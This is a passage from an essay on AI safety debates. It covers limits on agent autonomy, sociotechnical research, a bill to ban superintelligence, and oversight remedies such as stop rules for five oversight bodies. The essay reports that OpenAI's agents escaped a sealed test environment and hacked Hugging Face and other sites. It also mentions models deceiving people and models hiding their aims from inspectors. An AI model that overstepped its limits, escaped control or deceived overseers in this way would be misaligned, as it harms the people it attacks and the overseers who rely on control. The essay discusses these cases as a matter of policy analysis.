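Mitchell and colleagues then examine how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, equity, efficiency and safety. Sometimes the benefits and the risks both grow. An agent that needs less guidance gets more done, for example, but may also replace an employee. For privacy, safety and security, they think more autonomy mostly adds risk. Up to the fourth level of autonomy, developers decide what code the agent can use, and can stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might get round these limits in a way the developers didn't foresee. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify this risk.

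Mitchell and colleagues doubt that AI agents have agency in the philosophical sense, but a program can override a safeguard without that kind of agency. They also describe how, in 1980, American computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems.

The rule is hard to apply. Programmers now routinely use AI agents that write and run code, which puts those agents on the fifth level. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". That definition would exempt an agent in a sealed test environment, where OpenAI meant to keep its own agents. Under this definition, OpenAI's agents were semi-autonomous until they found a way out, which made them fully autonomous. A limit on autonomy therefore works only if somebody can verify that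 the agent will stay within it. Mitchell and colleagues ask for better ways to verify this, which is a large part of what AI safety researchers work on.

Companies also had little reason to adopt the limit voluntarily. Shortly after the paper came out, a Chinese start-up released an agent called Manus and advertised it as fully autonomous. Mitchell told All Tech Is Human, in *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*, that Manus was an example of what she had worried about.

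Even if every company obeyed the rule, a fourth-level agent could still replace most of the bank's staff. A president could also rule through obedient agents that used only the tools they were given.

### Broadening AI safety research

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson observed that AI companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their existing products while saying they were investing heavily in safety research. Britain had just put £100 million into a task force on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson argued that technical research alone could not limit the dangers, and called for the field to take a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a model together with the people, companies and rules around it. For example, an engineer might show that a shutdown command works, while sociotechnical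 researchers might find that the only employee allowed to use it would lose her bonus for doing so.

*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* builds on their article and proposes studying AI systems as parts of larger social systems. Participants in a workshop that Lazar helped to organise noted that most AI safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, according to Stanford University's summary, but they were less clear about what those groups should do.

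The British government took a different approach. Its task force became the AI Safety Institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) says the institute has shifted from ethical concerns towards cyberwarfare and catastrophic risks, and treats this as a sign that the risks are serious. Lazar and Nelson could reply that even if the government is right about these risks, it may still be studying them too narrowly.

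Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, checked whether AI safety research was as narrow as its reputation suggests. They worry that people who associate safety with extinction will resist safety measures if they doubt predictions of extinction, and that researchers with other motives will feel excluded. On 1 November 2023 they searched two academic databases for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 after screening.

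They sorted the 383 papers into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails because some of its training examples are mislabelled. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction. This group also contained the papers that directly discussed extinction.

This is good evidence that many people do useful safety work without thinking about extinction. It is weaker evidence about how the whole field divides its effort because, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, the search mostly left out preprints and forums, where a lot of alignment research appears.

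Counting papers also doesn't show which dangers the research would prevent. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare AI safety with aviation safety, and much of the comparison holds, since both fields test systems in simulators before anyone relies on them. Unlike an aircraft, though, a model might deliberately hide its aims from an inspector, and a method for handling bad labels wouldn't expose the deception.

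*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) recommends judging each effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without drawing arbitrary lines between such efforts. This seems right, and it means that a paper on bad labels and a paper on deceptive models could both deserve funding, for different reasons.

### Getting the two camps to cooperate

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, focus more on the quarrel between researchers. They describe two stereotypes, "Ethics" and "Alignment", and argue that few people fit either. For example, someone might think that AI will soon do most jobs, that AI companies are undemocratic, and that extinction is unlikely. Research on political conflict suggests that when people sort themselves into two opposed groups, they find it easier to caricature each other and harder to act together. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their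 references to protect individuals, which suggests that feelings were running high.

They suggest that governments make different departments responsible for different harms, and that researchers from both sides test disputed claims together. They also want more "surprising validators", people who say publicly that the other side is right about something. For example, a critic of hype might admit that some recent progress is real, and an alignment researcher might admit that talk of extinction can help AI companies.

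Bristow and colleagues accept that the disagreement is real. They think much of it is about how likely uncontrollable AI is, and that this affects how people would spend money and whether they trust each other's motives. Politeness won't settle that question, but joint tests can settle smaller ones, as survey experiments have partly done for the claim that concern about existential risk distracts people from present harms.

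Dividing the work between departments can also keep a subject off the agenda of important meetings. Swali (2023), in *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK’s AI Safety Summit*, published by the think tank Chatham House, complained that the summit's programme referred to "global inequalities" but never to gender. Many of Swali's suggestions would have fitted under the organisers' own headings. For example, a biological weapon could damage fertility and affect women and men differently, and criminals could use advanced models to harass women with deepfakes.

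Later summits changed this only slightly. The closing statement of the 2025 summit in Paris listed gender equality alongside safety among the subjects for a global discussion of AI, but Britain and the United States didn't sign it. The hosts had also dropped "safety" from the event's name, calling it the AI Action Summit, and India called the 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. Gender was mentioned just as the meetings were becoming less focused on safety, which isn't what Swali had asked for.

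### Banning superintelligence

In February 2026, Transformer was still complaining that the left had ceded the AI debate to the right. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, two leading progressives, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. According to Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

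The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but that it faces long odds in a Republican Congress. Some people who worry about superintelligence have reservations about the bill. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call, in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), that a more measured approach was needed.

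One difficulty is deciding what the ban covers. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that the company's president thought might qualify as artificial general intelligence, so a court could decide that the ban already applied to a product on sale. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities such as deceiving people, which models have already done in experiments. The new department would have to interpret these terms, which would give it a lot of power.

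Another difficulty is who would advise the department. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Sanders says that the people, not a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs", must determine the future. But the summary provides for a board of AI experts and doesn't mention seats for workers or people living near data centres. A feminist critic would want to know how those people could influence the department between elections.

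Earlier in the year, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a different bill. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* reports that it would stop construction of new data centres until laws dealt with environmental damage, electricity prices and job losses, and shared the industry's wealth with the public. These aims are structural, but fewer data centres would also mean fewer chips for training and running dangerous models. People could support the bill without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

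An article in The Nation (2026) nevertheless contrasted the two sponsors, saying that Sanders responds to the industry's exaggerated stories while Ocasio-Cortez listens to experts and to people AI has harmed. The contrast is less persuasive because they sponsored the same bill.

Other writers on the left take the risk seriously and want tougher regulation. Phillips reminds those who dismiss it as hype that the wolf eventually comes in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf". Jacobin, which first published Phillips's essay, describes the remedy as a "pincer movement" of labour power and state regulation. Current Affairs, in *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, leaves open whether AI could cause extinction, but argues that its other catastrophic harms are reason enough not to leave it to private companies.

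### The November statement

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, one of the best-known organisations working on extinction risk, led a public statement against Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape control, of using safety as a brand, and of lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. Gebru had been making much the same criticisms of the industry for years.

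Some critical scholars were among the roughly 90 signatories listed at the launch. They included Émile Torres, who coined "TESCREAL" with Gebru; Simone Browne, who studies the surveillance of Black people; Rumman Chowdhury, who tests AI systems for bias; and Katharina Pistor, a legal scholar who writes about capital. Torres would probably apply the "TESCREAL" label to some of the other signatories. Bender, Hanna, Gebru and Mitchell were not on the list at the launch, but the total passed 1,000 within a week, so any of them may have signed later.

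The coalition could be this broad because the statement doesn't propose a policy. Its signatories include the founder of PauseAI and Guillaume Verdon, a leading effective accelerationist, and the two would disagree about almost any law on AI. The statement had no obvious effect on investors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that the company raised more than $81 billion the next day, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

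### The case for refusing the alliance

Bender and Hanna think such alliances do harm. The description of *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, says that voters widely rejected data centres and AI boosters in the November elections, and criticises leading Democrats for responding by getting closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" "grifters".

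A town that votes against a data centre has made a clear demand, and it is reasonable to worry that its representatives might trade that demand for rules about future models. Many safety researchers have ties to AI companies, so those rules might suit the companies well. If the danger from future models is imaginary, as Bender and Hanna believe, the town would have given up its demand for nothing.

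But this argues against bad bargains and doesn't justify rejecting everyone who worries about AI safety. People who fear misalignment also have a reason to oppose the data centre, and could add votes against it. Before joining an alliance, a critic could ask whether its proposals would bind the companies and whether the town would have to give anything up. Bender and Hanna could campaign alongside PauseAI for a construction ban while still calling its forecasts nonsense.

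### What each remedy would do

The proposals come down to six remedies, and none of them deals with everything:

| Remedy | Who supports it | What it would slow most | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on autonomy | Mitchell and colleagues | AI acting against human intent | Rulers with obedient AI |
| Liability | California's attorney general and a public interest law group | AI acting against human intent | Lawful uses, and harm too large to pay for |
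| Disclosure of incidents | Structural critics and many safety researchers | AI acting against human intent | Losses of influence that involve no incident |
| Worker and public voice | Phillips, AI Now, Bristow and colleagues | Gradual disempowerment and power concentration | Unintended goals learned in training |
| A halt to development | Sanders and Casar, PauseAI | All three routes, while it lasts | Models that already exist |
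| Technical alignment research | Most AI safety researchers | AI acting against human intent | Misuse by whoever controls the AI |

Two lawsuits are testing liability for the actions of AI agents. A public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that the company is responsible for what its agents do (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the group's claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of rogue agents were running without proper safeguards. The group thus calls the agents rogue and also blames the company, though many commentators had treated these positions as alternatives. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the second suit in November. Anthropic has warned that the law on autonomous agents remains unsettled (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability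 Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

Liability works badly for the largest disasters. Even if the plaintiffs win, a company can't pay more than it has, and an extinction would leave nobody to sue. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of doing $15 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $15 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1.5 billion. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $5 billion on a precaution that would remove the risk, although everyone else would want it to.

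Liability can also discourage disclosure, since a company that admits to an accident may be giving evidence to the people suing it. Futrelle reports that Reuters revealed a hack of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents before the company acknowledged it, and that outside researchers uncovered the agents' attack on the software repository RubyGems. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of obstructing investigations. American aviation offers a partial solution. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but accidents still lead to investigations and lawsuits. AI companies could have similar protection for reporting near misses, as long as it didn't cover attacks on other people.

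Some of the ways that workers and the public could have a say give them little power. Bristow and colleagues list public consultations as examples of democratic governance, including projects that OpenAI funded and a forum that Meta organised. A company can more easily ignore a consultation it paid for than a union whose members run its data centres, though that may change once AI can do those members' jobs.

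Technical alignment research is the only remedy that works directly on a model's goals. Lazar and Nelson are right that it isn't enough, and better alignment could help a dictator. But workers can't remove a model's hidden goal by voting, and halting AI development only postpones the problem if nobody uses the time to solve it.

### Is there time to ask everyone?

The hardest disagreement among people who accept both concerns is about time. Structural critics want the people affected to have a real say, which is slow. Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion, often cited as a success, first met on the subject in November 2016, 18 months before the referendum. AI systems can cause harm much faster, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within days.

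But participation isn't always slower. On Toyota's production lines, any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord for help, and the line stops if nobody fixes the fault quickly. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. Their managers overruled them, and seven people died. Letting the engineers stop the launch would have taken less time than the inquiry that later confirmed their warning. OpenAI had a similar chance to act early, because one of its teams had noticed agents breaking the rules weeks before the attack.

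It therefore helps to treat stopping a system differently from starting it again. Suppose that five bodies oversee an AI company, such as a regulator, a union, a group of outside scientists, a court and a citizens' panel. Each has a 60% chance of recognising a real danger in time, and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when there is none. If they judge independently, the rule for stopping makes a large difference:

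| Who has to agree to stop | Chance of stopping a real danger | Chance of stopping for no reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 99% | 23% |
| At least three of the five | 68% | 0.1% |

Letting any one body stop the system is faster and more inclusive than waiting for a majority. It causes many more false alarms, but people can correct those by restarting the system, whereas they may not be able to undo a catastrophe. The decision to restart could take longer and involve more people. Requiring all five bodies to agree to a restart would also make a coup harder.

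The figures depend on the five bodies being independent. If they all relied on the company's own reports, they would tend to miss the same dangers, and adding more bodies would hardly help. Each body would need its own access to the models, as well as people who could understand what it found. A citizens' panel may find these hard to get.

Broad participation is much harder to combine with speed when the danger comes from outside the country. A union in California can stop a data centre there but not one in China. President Trump says that whoever wins the race to superintelligence wins altogether, and anyone who believes this will see every stop as helping a rival. Some people in the industry told Casar that the United States shouldn't pause without an international agreement. Negotiating one takes time, and diplomats usually do it in private. But legislators can vote on a treaty before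 it takes effect, and a treaty could let inspectors raise an alarm without permission.
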